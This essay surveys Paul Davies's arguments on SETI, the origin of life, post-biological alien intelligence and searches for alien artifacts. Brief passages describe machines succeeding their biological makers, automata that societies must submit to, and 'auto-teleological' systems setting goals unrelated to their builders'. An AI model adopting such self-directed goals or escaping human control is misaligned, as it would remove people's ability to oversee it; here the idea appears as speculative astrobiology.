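# Paul Davies on post-biological intelligence, SETI and the future of AI

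## Who is Paul Davies, and does Davies think anyone is out there?

Paul Davies, born in London in 1946, is a theoretical physicist, cosmologist and astrobiologist who directs the Beyond Center for Fundamental Concepts in Science at Arizona State University. Most of his research concerns quantum gravity, black holes, the early universe and the nature of time. His Arizona State University staff profile, *Paul Davies*, also lists about 30 books, the 1995 Templeton Prize and early advocacy of the idea that life on Earth may have started on Mars. His book on the search for alien intelligence, *The Eerie Silence*, came out in 2010. At the time, he was chairing the International Academy of Astronautics' SETI Post-Detection Science and Technology Taskgroup, which considers what should happen if the search succeeds.

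Davies doubts that intelligent aliens exist, but he thinks that if very old ones do, they are probably machines. These two views are easy to confuse. His doubt is less famous and rests on a separate argument about the origin of life.

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, has traditionally meant listening for radio or laser signals. Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison urged a systematic radio search in 1959, and the astronomer Frank Drake began one in April 1960 with a 26-metre dish in West Virginia. In *The eerie silence*, a Physics World article that shares the book's title, Davies (2010) says astronomers usually point a telescope at a promising star for about half an hour and listen on a billion or more narrow channels at once. Fifty years of searching had found nothing but a few oddities, hence the title. The most famous oddity, the "Wow!" signal of August 1977, lasted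 72 seconds, and astronomers have never detected it again.

Davies doesn't find the silence especially eerie. He told Cooper (2009), in the interview *Paul Davies*, that he chose the title *The Eerie Silence* for enthusiasts who expect a galaxy full of radio traffic. He expects no message himself because radio signals travel only at the speed of light. In 2010, aliens 500 light-years away would have seen the Earth of 1510. Our first radio signals would take about another 400 years to reach them, and a reply would take 500 more. The searches have also covered very little. Carrigan (2010), reviewing the book for Physics Today, cites the SETI astronomer Jill Tarter, who compared all of them combined to one glass of water from the ocean. Davies therefore bases his doubt mainly on biology rather than on the failure to hear anything.

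### The big unknown in the Drake equation

Drake wrote down an equation for N, the number of communicating civilisations in the galaxy:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

- R*: the rate at which Sun-like stars form in the galaxy
- f_p: the fraction of those stars that have planets
- n_e: the average number of Earth-like planets in each planetary system
- f_l: the fraction of those planets on which life emerges
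- f_i: the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves
- f_c: the fraction of those on which a technological civilisation able to communicate emerges
- L: the average lifetime of a communicating civilisation

Astronomers have made good progress on the first three factors, mostly by finding planets around other stars. In a paper for a 2015 symposium, which appears in the SETI Institute's *The True Nature of Aliens*, Davies says that f_l now overwhelmingly dominates the uncertainty in N. Biologists may disagree about whether intelligence is a freak, like the elephant's trunk, or something evolution keeps reinventing, like the eye, but they know that Darwinian evolution can get from a microbe to a human being. Nobody knows the process that gets from chemistry to life, and Davies argues that without it there is no basis for calculating a probability.

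N depends heavily on f_l. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the other factors multiply to 100. If life always arises on Earth-like planets, f_l is 1 and the galaxy holds 100 civilisations. If life arises on one such planet in a trillion, f_l is 10⁻¹² and N is 10⁻¹⁰, or one civilisation for every ten billion galaxies like ours. Present-day chemistry doesn't rule out either value of f_l.

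Davies is not hopeful that laboratory work could narrow the range. Experiments since Stanley Miller's in 1952 have made some of life's ingredients, but he thinks they go only a tiny way toward producing life. They also deal mainly with what he calls the hardware. A living cell runs on coded instructions, error correction and translation, and the origin of this "software" needs a separate explanation. He adds that even if biologists built a living cell from scratch, they would show what a scientist can do with purified substances and a goal in mind, but reveal little about what happens in a pond.

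The weak point in this argument is that knowing how something happens doesn't tell us how likely it is. Davies partly concedes this in his Physics World article, where he lists both f_l and f_i as "huge unknowns" before settling on f_l as the bigger. The philosopher David Papineau, whose review The Week summarised, thought Davies had picked the wrong one. Papineau thought that simple life is probably common and that the improbable step is from crow or chimpanzee intelligence to ours, which leaves a universe with plenty of animals and "nobody worth talking to". Whether the rare step is life or intelligence, SETI would have few if any civilisations to detect.

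### Does an early start mean an easy start?

Most people in the field are more optimistic than Davies. Drake favours a value of f_l close to 1. The biologist Christian de Duve called life a "cosmic imperative", meaning that it is almost bound to appear wherever conditions are right. Hughes (2026), in *Most experts now believe aliens exist. Here’s what convinced them*, reports a survey in which 86.6% of astrobiologists agreed that extraterrestrial life likely exists somewhere, and 58.2% agreed when the question was about complex or intelligent life. (The universe is big enough that they could be right even if f_l is minuscule.)

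Davies regards much of this as fashion. In the 1960s the prevailing view was that life was a fluke. Francis Crick called its origin "almost a miracle", and Jacques Monod agreed. Opinion has since reversed, without any discovery about how life began to justify the change. In *Eerie Errors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson picked out this point as one of the book's gems.

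The optimists' one piece of evidence is that life on Earth started early. Carl Sagan concluded from this that the origin of life must be highly probable: "as soon as conditions permit, up it pops!"

Davies calls this the "up-it-pops" fallacy and answers it with an argument from the physicist Brandon Carter. The argument assumes that the path from chemistry to intelligence includes several hard steps. Carter (2007) explains in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* that a hard step would happen eventually given unlimited time but is unlikely in the time available. On nearly all planets, at least one step never happens, so intelligence doesn't evolve. On the few where every step happens before the star makes the planet uninhabitable, the steps are evenly spaced on average. With n hard steps in a habitable period of length T, the average gap is T/(n + 1). This gap doesn't depend on how improbable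 each step was, because those odds cancel out.

For Earth, Davies opens the window 3.8 billion years ago and closes it about 800 million years from now, when the Sun will have made the surface too hot for life. Five hard steps divide those 4.6 billion years into six gaps of a little under 800 million years each. So if the origin of life was the first hard step, we should expect to find that it happened fairly quickly, however unlikely it was, because where life started late, evolution ran out of time to produce intelligent observers.

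The logic is sound, but Davies simplifies the history. He credits the five steps to Carter's original 1983 paper, which proposed only one or two. Carter raised the number in 2007, after climate research had cut the estimate of Earth's remaining habitable time from about five billion years to one. More awkwardly for Davies, Carter's five-step version omits the origin of life, which Carter treats as an easy step. He includes it only in a six-step version in which life began on Mars and reached Earth in meteorites, a possibility he takes from Davies.

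Others doubt that there were any hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues suggest that humans arrived late because the Earth's surface became habitable for creatures like us only after billions of years of successive environmental stages. They offer this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted Carter.

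The best recent case against Davies accepts Carter's selection effect and tries to overcome it. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) compares the hypothesis that abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, is fast on a planet like ours with the hypothesis that it is slow. If T is the lifespan of the biosphere, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life, the odds in favour of "fast" are at least T/2t. Microfossils 3.7 billion years old make t about 0.7 billion years and the odds just under 4 to 1. But a 2024 study dated the last common ancestor of all known life to 4.2 billion years ago, which reduces t to 0.2 billion years and raises the odds to 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. Kipping cautions that the new date may not survive scrutiny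 and that conditions like the early Earth's may themselves be rare.

Someone who began by thinking a slow origin a thousand times likelier than a fast one would, after updating by 13 to 1, still think it about 77 times likelier. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, show why the early date can't shift the odds further. Once the rate of abiogenesis is low enough, an early start fits every lower rate about equally well, so long as the universe has enough planets for somebody to exist somewhere. They conclude that the early start does not rule out life being very rare. That seems right, and it vindicates Davies on the narrow point that Sagan's inference was too quick. But it gives no reason to think that life is rare, and what evidence there is from timing favours life being common.

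### Looking for a second origin

Davies does propose a way to test whether life starts readily in Earth-like conditions. If it does, it should have started many times on Earth itself, and descendants of another origin might still be here. He calls such a hidden population a "shadow biosphere". All the life that biologists have examined shares a genetic code and the same basic biochemistry, which points to one common ancestor. But most species are microbes, and biologists have studied few of them closely. The standard techniques are designed to detect standard biochemistry, so a microbe with a radically different biochemistry could easily go unnoticed.

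Davies argues that our kind of life would not necessarily have wiped out any rival long ago, because different microbes can compete for many of the same resources in the same place without either eliminating the other.

A single well-established case of a second origin of life on Earth would settle the main question, since it would be extraordinary for life to start twice here and never on any other Earth-like planet. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, likewise found that one independent origin would be much stronger evidence than life's early start on Earth. Life on Mars would be harder to interpret because the two planets have exchanged rocks for billions of years, so Martian microbes might be related to us.

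In 2010, Felisa Wolfe-Simon, Davies and ten co-authors reported in *Science* the best-known candidate for strange life on Earth, a bacterium that they said could use arsenic in place of phosphorus. Two papers refuted this in 2012, and Science News' *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic* described a microbe that merely tolerates arsenic and is very good at scavenging phosphorus. According to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025), *Science* retracted the paper in July 2025 because its experiments did not support its conclusions, without alleging misconduct, and most of the authors objected.

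No one has found a shadow biosphere since. That is only weak evidence for the pessimists and against de Duve, because *Schrödinger and the Possible Existence of Different Types of Life* makes the same point Davies made in 2010, that microscopes, culture media and genetic surveys may all be the wrong tools. The search is still worth running, because finding a shadow biosphere would support de Duve.

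### Probably alone

*The Eerie Silence* was warmly received. Carrigan called it the best and most current view of the subject, though he dismissed the suggestion that aliens might have used up the universe's missing magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole). Davies gives his own answer on the second-to-last page: "we are probably the only intelligent beings in the observable universe". He adds that he would not be very surprised if the solar system held the only life.

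This is a stronger claim than "nobody knows f_l". Using the invented numbers above and a low figure of a hundred billion galaxies in the observable universe, we are alone only if f_l is below about 10⁻¹³. One way to get from ignorance to "probably" is to treat every power of ten as equally likely. If f_l could lie anywhere from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the probability that it falls below that threshold is 87%. If the range ends at 10⁻²⁰, the probability is only 35%. No experiment has established where the range should end, so "probably" is a judgement about how hard the unknown chemistry is likely to be, and Drake can reasonably judge it differently.

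Times Higher Education's *Shoestring theories* describes Davies's verdict as provisional and Davies as "open to new evidence". According to Foust's review of *The Eerie Silence*, Davies reaches the verdict as a scientist, feels uneasy about it as a philosopher, and as a human being can think of no more thrilling discovery than proof that he is wrong. He would bet that no very old alien intelligences exist, so everything he says about alien machines describes what they would probably be like if they did.

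## Why does Davies expect advanced aliens to be machines?

Davies's argument is mainly about time. He expects machines to overtake human beings soon by astronomical standards, and a civilisation millions of years older than ours would have had plenty of time to go through the same change. The result would be post-biological intelligence, meaning intelligence in designed systems that have succeeded the living beings who first built them.

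He sets this out in chapter 8 of *The Eerie Silence* and again, in a single paragraph, in his paper for the 2015 symposium. He and the astronomer Martin Rees chaired that meeting, three days of talks by a dozen researchers at Chicheley Hall, north of London, and the SETI Institute published seven of the talks. Put into steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers already do much of the intellectual work on Earth.
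2. Designed systems will eventually outdo humans in almost every capacity.
3. Other technological civilisations, if there are any, go through the same change.
4. Biological intelligence is therefore short-lived. Either it destroys itself, as Carl Sagan feared warlike species would do with nuclear weapons, or machines succeed it.
5. A civilisation that has lasted a very long time, say ten million years, is past that point.
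6. So if we ever find an alien intelligence, it will very probably be post-biological.

In the 2015 paper, Davies doesn't state step 3, though the argument fails without it. His support for step 4 is weak. He says that "emotion-bound" biological intelligence won't last because it is "surely but a transitory phase", which more or less assumes what he has to show.

Davies gives more of a reason in the book, in a passage that Robin Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias. He says that computers can link up and pool their resources with little resistance, and that a network with no sense of self could redesign itself, merge with other systems and grow without fear. Hanson objects that our descendants could do all of this and still cherish who they are. That seems right, but it only shows that the winners might have a sense of self, and they would still have the advantage over us.

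Davies also makes stronger claims in the book than in 2015. According to extracts in Goodreads' *The Eerie Silence Quotes*, he thinks it "very likely—in fact inevitable" that biological intelligence is a fleeting phase, and "overwhelmingly likely" that any aliens we encounter will be post-biological. In 2015 he says only that flesh-and-blood beings are most unlikely to dominate an old civilisation, which allows that some may survive.

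### How the timing works

Davies calls L, the lifetime factor in the Drake equation, the least understood term after f_l. His argument depends on how that lifetime divides between a biological phase and a machine phase.

Suppose a civilisation spends 1,000 years as a biological society with radio and lasts ten million years in all. If civilisations arise at a steady rate and all follow this course, about 0.01% of those existing at any moment, or one in 10,000, are still biological. Even if the biological phase lasted 100,000 years, the share would be only 1%.

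This tells us what exists, whereas Davies's claim in the book is about what we would encounter. The odds that a first detection is of machines rather than living beings are roughly

odds = p × (T_m / T_b) × d

- p: the fraction of civilisations that get as far as the machine phase
- T_m and T_b: the average lengths of the machine and biological phases
- d: how easy a machine civilisation is to detect in a given year, compared with a biological one

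If every civilisation makes the change and both kinds are equally easy to detect, the odds are 9,999 to 1 in favour of machines. But if machines are 10,000 times harder to detect, the odds are about even.

Nobody knows the value of d. It could be tiny if machine intelligences retreat into a cyberspace of their own and lose interest in the physical universe, which Davies thinks might happen, according to Foust's review. It could also be greater than 1. The philosopher Susan Schneider points out in her symposium paper that silicon-based beings would be better at surviving long journeys through space, so they may be the first aliens we meet even if most civilisations are biological.

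Davies himself told Cooper of another complication, that a long-vanished civilisation might have left a beacon that runs for millions of years. In that case T_b should be the lifetime of the beacon. A society that lasted 1,000 years could then be detectable for as long as any machine civilisation, and the timing argument would be much weaker as a prediction about SETI. It would still be a good argument about which kind of intelligence is more common among old civilisations, provided the earlier steps hold.

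### Dick, Rees, Shostak and Schneider

The idea is older than *The Eerie Silence*. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, lists versions by MacGowan and Ordway in 1966, by Davies himself in 1995 and by the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak in 1998. MacGowan and Ordway thought any society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to their control, unless it keeps them stupid or regularly clears their memories.

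Steven Dick, a historian of science, thought that nobody had worked out the consequences of the idea. The oldest stars in our galaxy formed 10 to 11 billion years ago, and if intelligence usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, the first civilisations could have arisen four to five billion years ago. On Earth, serious work on AI began about a century after radio. Dick concludes that a civilisation that lasts more than 1,000 years after inventing computers has almost certainly become post-biological. He estimates that only one civilisation in a million is biological, because the biological phase takes up about 1,000 years of a billion-year history.

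Dick also gives a reason why societies would keep increasing their intelligence, which Davies's argument lacks. He calls it the Intelligence Principle: "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." He argues that knowledge is an advantage, so a society that chooses not to become more intelligent puts itself at risk. Genetic engineering might help, but Dick thinks the structure of the brain limits how far it can go, so further improvement would have to come from AI.

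Dick admits that little supports this. There is no accepted theory of how cultures evolve, even on Earth, and he says he can only extrapolate current trends. Societies also pursue goals other than knowledge, and he doesn't show that they must put knowledge first whenever these goals conflict with it.

Rees relies on physical limits instead. In his symposium paper he argues that chemistry and metabolism restrict the size and processing power of "wet" brains, perhaps to not much more than we have now, while nothing comparable restricts computers. Machines also don't need a biosphere, and space suits them better than a planet does. Like Davies, he thinks we would be very unlikely to find an alien civilisation during the brief period when it was still organic. Life on different planets wouldn't reach the same stage at the same time, and life around a star older than the Sun could have a head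 start of a billion years. In an essay for Nautilus he credits Davies with arguing for the same conclusion.

Shostak bases his case on how quickly machines could improve themselves. In a piece for Caltech's alumni, he wrote that he expects us to build thinking machines within two centuries of inventing radio. Those machines could then design better ones, improving far faster than our brains could through evolution or any upgrade. They could also repair themselves indefinitely. Shostak adds that the first such machine in a region of space might stay ahead of every later one, because even a short head start would allow a great many generations of improvement. If so, one early machine would be enough to make machines the leading intelligence in its part of the galaxy, even if most civilisations never built any.

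The short time between radio and AI suggests that aliens would be post-biological, and their greater age suggests that they would be far more intelligent than us. Neither shows that they would be made of silicon, so Schneider argues for that separately, though the others tend to treat the two questions as one. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, roughly ten million times slower than a microprocessor. A skull also limits how many neurons a brain can have, while a computer can fill a building or a city.

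### What counts as post-biological?

Rees and Schneider compare computers with brains that evolved. But a civilisation could also redesign its own living tissue. Its engineers then wouldn't need to fit a brain inside a skull, though they would still have to deal with slow neurons. Two other papers from the symposium show that "post-biological" could mean many different things.

The chemist Steven Benner starts with a definition of life that a NASA committee adopted in the 1990s, a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. In Darwinian evolution, mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, so many offspring have to die for a species to adapt, or even to keep the capacity to adapt. A species that can edit the genes it passes on can avoid this by removing harmful mutations and perhaps adding useful ones in advance. Benner thinks we may be about a scientific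 generation away from doing so, and that any aliens able to travel here would almost certainly have done it already, if only because DNA like ours couldn't withstand the radiation between the stars. Beings who gave up Darwinian evolution would no longer count as alive under the NASA definition, but Benner says we would simply change the definition.

Chrisantha Fernando of Google DeepMind wants to do the reverse, keeping evolution and dropping the living body. He defines a unit of life as something with a boundary, a metabolism and a system of information that controls it. A unit of evolution only has to multiply, vary and pass on its traits, and a program can do that. He argues that an intelligence must try out changes to itself to keep improving in ways its designer didn't foresee. Most changes will make it worse, so it has to keep the old version. When many copies run at once, he thinks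 the most efficient method is natural selection, in which the best copies overwrite all or part of the others.

Fernando proposes a population of learning programs that act like scientists. A program that makes a successful prediction gets to replicate, but it has to share the reward with any others that made the same prediction, so a new discovery brings the largest reward. He admits that all previous attempts at open-ended evolution in software failed and that he has no proof this would work.

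Benner's aliens would be biological but no longer evolve by natural selection, while Fernando's would be software that evolves by natural selection. Neither fits Davies's phrase, complex "designed and manufactured systems of the nth iteration", very well. In *"Designed Intelligence" (DI)*, published the same year, Davies (2015) proposed dropping the word "artificial", partly to include systems grown from engineered living cells. Ćirković and Bradbury likewise say in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* that post-biological evolution need not abandon biological material. They think the important change is from blind selection to deliberate improvement.

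On this broad reading, Davies's claim is fairly secure, because it is hard to imagine a technological civilisation going ten million years without deliberately altering what its members are made of or how they think. The narrower claim that advanced aliens would be machines in the ordinary sense relies on arguments from Rees and Schneider, who haven't ruled out engineered tissue.

### Would other civilisations go the same way?

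All of this generalises from one civilisation, ours, and machines haven't succeeded us yet. Schneider replies that it would be unwise to ignore the only example we have. She thinks it reasonable to suppose that other civilisations would also develop technologies to improve their intelligence and chances of survival, especially if they evolved under similar pressures. That is a fair defence of a best guess, but it doesn't show that machine successors are "inevitable".

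It may also look as if Davies is breaking his own rule, since he refuses to conclude from life on Earth that life is common elsewhere. He could answer that the cases differ. Nobody knows how chemistry produced life, whereas engineers do know how to make better computers. And the inevitability he has in mind begins only once a species has technology. In another passage that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, Davies doubts that science would ever have emerged if an asteroid had hit Paris in 1300 and destroyed European culture. (Hanson says most economic historians would put the chance of high technology arising within the next ten thousand years well above 10%.)

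Civilisations might also die before they can build their successors. Rees suggests that there could be a bottleneck at our own stage, when a species first develops powerful technology. But even if only one civilisation in 100 gets through, so that p is 0.01, the odds are still about 100 to 1 in favour of machines if both kinds are equally easy to detect. This is because civilisations that die young add few biological years to the total. Early deaths would leave fewer civilisations for us to find, so Sagan's fear of nuclear war does more to explain the silence than to support the case for machines.

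The odds would favour machines even if they lasted much less than ten million years. Dick cites estimates that an impact serious enough to bring down a civilisation happens about every 300,000 years. If every civilisation reached the machine phase and an impact ended that phase 300,000 years later, the odds would still be about 300 to 1 in favour of machines.

Civilisations that refuse to build such machines are a bigger problem for Davies's argument. If one civilisation in ten banned them, kept to the ban and still lasted ten million years, about 10% of old civilisations would be biological, a thousand times the original 0.01%. If machines were also nine times harder to detect, we would be equally likely to detect a biological civilisation or a machine one first.

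Dick considers something like this. He grants that AI enthusiasts may underestimate the moral constraints on replacing a whole species, and he mentions Francis Fukuyama's case for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature. He expects such objections to lose their force over time. Arithmetic supports him if bans are even slightly fragile. A ban with a one in 1,000 chance of collapsing in any given century would last 100,000 years on average, or 1% of ten million years. To keep its ban permanently, a society would have to become steadily better at enforcing it. Some societies might, but Davies's argument requires that few do.

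Biological beings might also survive alongside much cleverer machines. Hanson took Davies's point about rival microbes coexisting as a hint that our descendants may not be forced to adopt future ways. Such coexistence would fit what Davies said in 2015, but biological intelligence would then no longer be the fleeting phase he describes in the book.

### Do minds need biology?

Step 2 looks much stronger at the end of 2026 than it did at the symposium. At that time, Shostak reported that engineers knew how to build a machine that was excellent at one narrow task or mediocre at many, and Schneider wrote that the human brain was far more intelligent than any computer. Today a single general-purpose model can prove new theorems, write software and explain both in plain language. "Almost every capacity" is still a forecast, especially for physical work. People also still build and run the machines,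 so AI is not yet an example of designed systems succeeding their makers.

This progress in AI doesn't make aliens any more likely to exist. That depends mainly on f_l, the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts.

Fernando mentions philosophers who think intelligence requires life. He replies that life may have been the only way for intelligence to arise from scratch on a planet, but that engineers can extract its principles and use them in something that isn't alive. A machine that proves new theorems is good evidence for his view.

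It is much less clear whether such a machine would be conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, argue that consciousness doesn't depend on having our particular biology. UC Riverside's *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says* (2026) compares this to a cup, which can hold water whether it is made of glass or plastic. Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument has three premises: the universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species, these species are made of substantially different materials, and some of the differently made ones are conscious. They base the third on the principle that it would be strange if, of all those species, only the ones built like us were conscious. They call this principle Copernican, after the astronomer who argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the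 universe.

This argument concerns creatures that evolved, and Schwitzgebel and Pober disagree about how far it extends. In *New Paper in Draft*, Schwitzgebel calls the step to computer chips "complicated and uncertain". According to Universe Today, Pober doubts that today's silicon qualifies, while Schwitzgebel is more open to it. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* holds that we may presume sophisticated aliens to be conscious, but not machines designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. Whether that presumption covers an alien machine ten million years old would depend on how the machine came about.

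Davies's prediction doesn't depend on whether the machines are conscious, because a machine that felt nothing could still outlast its makers and be detected by a telescope. For Rees, the answer determines whether we should welcome a future that belongs to machines or find it bleak. Davies would also have trouble using Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument. They start with a thousand sophisticated species, but he thinks there is probably only one intelligent species in the observable universe, so he would have to assume that the rest are beyond it.

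## What would such an intelligence be like, and could it be found?

In *The Eerie Silence*, Davies calls such machines auto-teleological super-systems, or ATSs. "Auto-teleological" means directed towards a purpose of its own. An ATS is a very advanced designed system that sets its own goals, which may be unrelated to those of whoever built its distant ancestors.

Davies imagines several forms that alien intelligence might take. Times Higher Education quotes him describing "super-cyborgs riding commandeered comets" and computers nested like Russian dolls around spinning black holes. His most extreme example is a quantum computer that sits in "the coldest possible environment" and doesn't have "much interest in the physical Universe".

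### Why a quantum mind would want the cold

An ordinary computer works with bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a combination of both. Describing n qubits fully takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 qubits need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum algorithm makes the numbers attached to wrong answers cancel out and those attached to right answers reinforce each other. This only works while the qubits keep their delicate relationship to one another, which physicists call coherence. In Edge's *Time Loops*, Davies says that a system that maintains coherence can process a "staggeringly bigger" amount of information than a classical one. (Reading out the result gives only n bits, so the advantage is limited to certain kinds of problem.)

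Heat destroys coherence because warm surroundings give off radiation and jostle the qubits, and each disturbance scrambles the calculation a little. Many of today's quantum computers run at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps even the emptiest parts of space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so an alien machine of that type would still need a refrigerator there, though it would have much less heat to remove than one near a star. Cold also reduces the minimum energy an ordinary computer needs to erase a bit, which is proportional to the temperature.

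The physicist Frank Wilczek has a similar view. According to Centauri Dreams, he thinks that quantum intelligence would work best in cold, dark places, and that an advanced machine civilisation might want to be left alone. He also expects fast minds to be small. In one cycle of a 10-gigahertz computer, light travels only three centimetres, so parts further apart than that can't exchange signals within a cycle.

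The same limit makes conversation between stars unattractive. An exchange with a star 100 light-years away takes 200 years, which would seem like two billion years to a mind that ran ten million times faster than ours. We might also have little to say that interested such a mind. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2010) compares this to how little effort we put into talking to yeast.

Such a mind might stay at home for these reasons. But even if it cared only about its own calculations, it would have a practical interest in the physical universe, because it would still need energy and spare parts and could be damaged in a collision.

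### Looking for technology instead of messages

Foust quotes Davies's advice to "stop viewing alien motives and activities through human eyes". If we can't guess what an ATS would want to say, or whether it would want to say anything, we should look for technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology. Davies told Cooper that we are much more likely to stumble on an unintended trace than on a deliberate message. He compares the task to that of a detective trying to work out whether a death was murder or natural.

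The search could cover almost anything, so Davies needs a way to narrow it. In *Searching for alien artifacts on the moon*, Davies and Wagner (2013) argue that cost should matter more than plausibility. Scientists already collect huge amounts of data for other reasons, and checking them for signs of alien technology costs little extra. In his SETI Institute paper, Davies extends this to any astronomical, biological, geological or planetary database that is easy to access. He had already discussed biological, geological and physical traces, including possible ones on Earth, in *Footprints of alien technology* (2012).

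His examples vary a good deal in how seriously he takes them:

- **Beacons.** A beacon that broadcasts in many directions doesn't require its makers to know that we exist. Davies complained to Cooper in 2009 that nobody had searched for beacons systematically, although the technology was available.
- **Odd objects nearby.** An artificially square crater would be an obvious clue. Davies thought that people would already have noticed anything peculiar on Mars, and that the asteroid belt was a likelier hiding place but very hard to search.
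- **Messages in genomes.** Aliens or their probes could have used viruses to write a message into the DNA of living things on Earth. A simple program could look for one in public databases. Davies told Times Higher Education that this was a "crackpot idea" and that success would leave him "truly staggered".
- **Missing magnetic monopoles.** Some theories predict that the Big Bang produced large numbers of these particles, but physicists have never confirmed one. Davies wonders whether aliens used them up as a source of energy.

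Quill, in *Book Review*, found this sort of example "a little wild". Carrigan objects that the physicist Alan Guth's theory of inflation explains the missing monopoles much better. In that theory, the early universe expanded so fast that it spread them too thinly to find. Davies told Cooper that he meant his examples as illustrations, not serious suggestions. He also said the alien explanation would be more credible if monopoles were missing from some regions but not others. Mining would produce this pattern, which nobody has found, whereas inflation would make monopoles scarce everywhere.

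### A search of the Moon

Davies and Wagner's proposal is much more practical. Robert Wagner, then an undergraduate at Arizona State University, checked images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. The Moon is close, and its surface changes very slowly because it has no weather or moving plates. They consider four kinds of trace: messages, scientific instruments, rubbish, and the scars of mining or construction.

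The orbiter had been photographing the Moon since 2009 at a resolution of up to 50 centimetres per pixel. When Davies and Wagner wrote their paper in 2011, the camera had covered more than a quarter of the surface and over 340,000 images were public. They expected about a million once it had covered the whole surface. Each image has 500 million pixels, and a person needs 30 to 60 minutes to examine one closely enough to spot something like an old Surveyor lander. At that rate, a million images would take one person 250 to 500 years of full-time work.

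They suggest recruiting tens of thousands of volunteers over the internet, as the Moon Zoo website was already doing for lunar features in general. With 20,000 volunteers, each would have to spend 25 to 50 hours for every image to be viewed once. But volunteers skip images and disagree about what is interesting.

Software is faster than searching by eye. Wagner had written a program that checked about 200 images an hour for likely pits, so a single copy could get through a million images in seven months. But it could find only features he had specified, which is fairly easy to do for regular shapes and sharp angles but not for a smooth surface half buried in dust. Davies and Wagner give no figure for the cost of either method, but call it "relatively modest" because NASA was taking the pictures anyway.

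The images are good enough to show technology. People have used them to find the Apollo landing sites and uncrewed American and Soviet probes, though they knew roughly where to look. Davies and Wagner also point to the lunar poles, where some spots get almost constant sunlight and would suit solar panels. The camera had covered the poles well and shown no obvious panels. Searching other hiding places would require new missions. Lava tubes would protect objects almost indefinitely, but an orbiting camera can't see inside them. Finding buried nuclear waste would require a gamma-ray detector. Plutonium would be especially strong evidence, because any that the Moon formed with would have decayed long ago.

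The biggest problem is time. Meteorite impacts might take hundreds of millions of years to bury something tens of metres across, but dust would probably coat an instrument within a few centuries. Davies and Wagner think the best hope is a visit within the last few million years. If aliens came once, at a random moment in the solar system's 4.5-billion-year history, the chance that they came in the last five million years is about 0.1%.

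Davies and Wagner also rely on two assumptions that Davies rejects elsewhere. They assume that the aliens reason roughly as we do in order to decide what to look for, and they adopt, "for the purposes of this paper", the optimistic view that life starts fairly easily. Neither assumption weakens the proposal much, since they admit that the chance of success is exceedingly low and defend the search because it would cost little.

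Others have since taken up the general idea. According to daviddarling.info, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Ravi Kumar Kopparapu suggested a year later that Mars might also hold traces visible from orbit. Centauri Dreams describes a survey by Clément Vidal and colleagues of ways to detect technosignatures, including searches of existing archives. But Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, still calls artifact searches "underdeveloped". Better software should help, and Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, recommends using AI to flag anything unusual in a large dataset, so that programmers would not have to specify in advance what an alien object looks like.

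### Where is everybody?

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in the 1950s, according to Tomaswick's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2026). The machines Davies describes would make the question harder to answer, because they would outlast biological civilisations and travel better.

Suppose one civilisation arises in the galaxy every 100,000 years. If each lasts 1,000 years, there will usually be none besides our own. If each becomes a machine civilisation and lasts ten million years, there will be about 100 at any time. Machines are likely to dominate because they last longer, but this also makes their absence more surprising.

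Ivliev estimates how easily probes could spread through the galaxy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. It could cross 100 light-years in 10,000 years and the whole galaxy in ten million years, about 0.1% of the galaxy's age. Sending one to each of the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light-years would take one launch a year for 10,000 years. If each successful probe then built two or three more from local materials, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

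Davies told Cooper that he doesn't put much credence in Fermi's paradox because nobody has cause to send us a message. But Fermi's question is also about visits. Davies partly recognises this, because he added that it might be odd if there were "no signs whatsoever" of alien technology. That would be odd only if there were aliens to leave signs, and Davies thinks we are probably alone in the observable universe. If he is right, we should expect to find nothing.

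We can't tell from the silence whether old machine civilisations are common. Someone who thinks they are could say that they are silent by nature. If every ATS ends up as a cold, self-absorbed quantum computer, we would see what we see now, but we would also see it if there were no aliens at all. Further failed searches wouldn't settle the question, because they would only count against civilisations that are easier to detect. For example, Ivliev cites an infrared survey that looked for galaxies where a civilisation was turning much of the starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious cases.

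*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) reads too much into the apparent absence of alien colonisation. It assumes that old societies or "super-AIs" probably exist or have existed and that they have evolved morally. Since they don't seem to colonise everything, it concludes that we probably shouldn't aim to either. But we would expect to see the same thing if there were no super-AIs to learn from.

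### A window of twenty doublings

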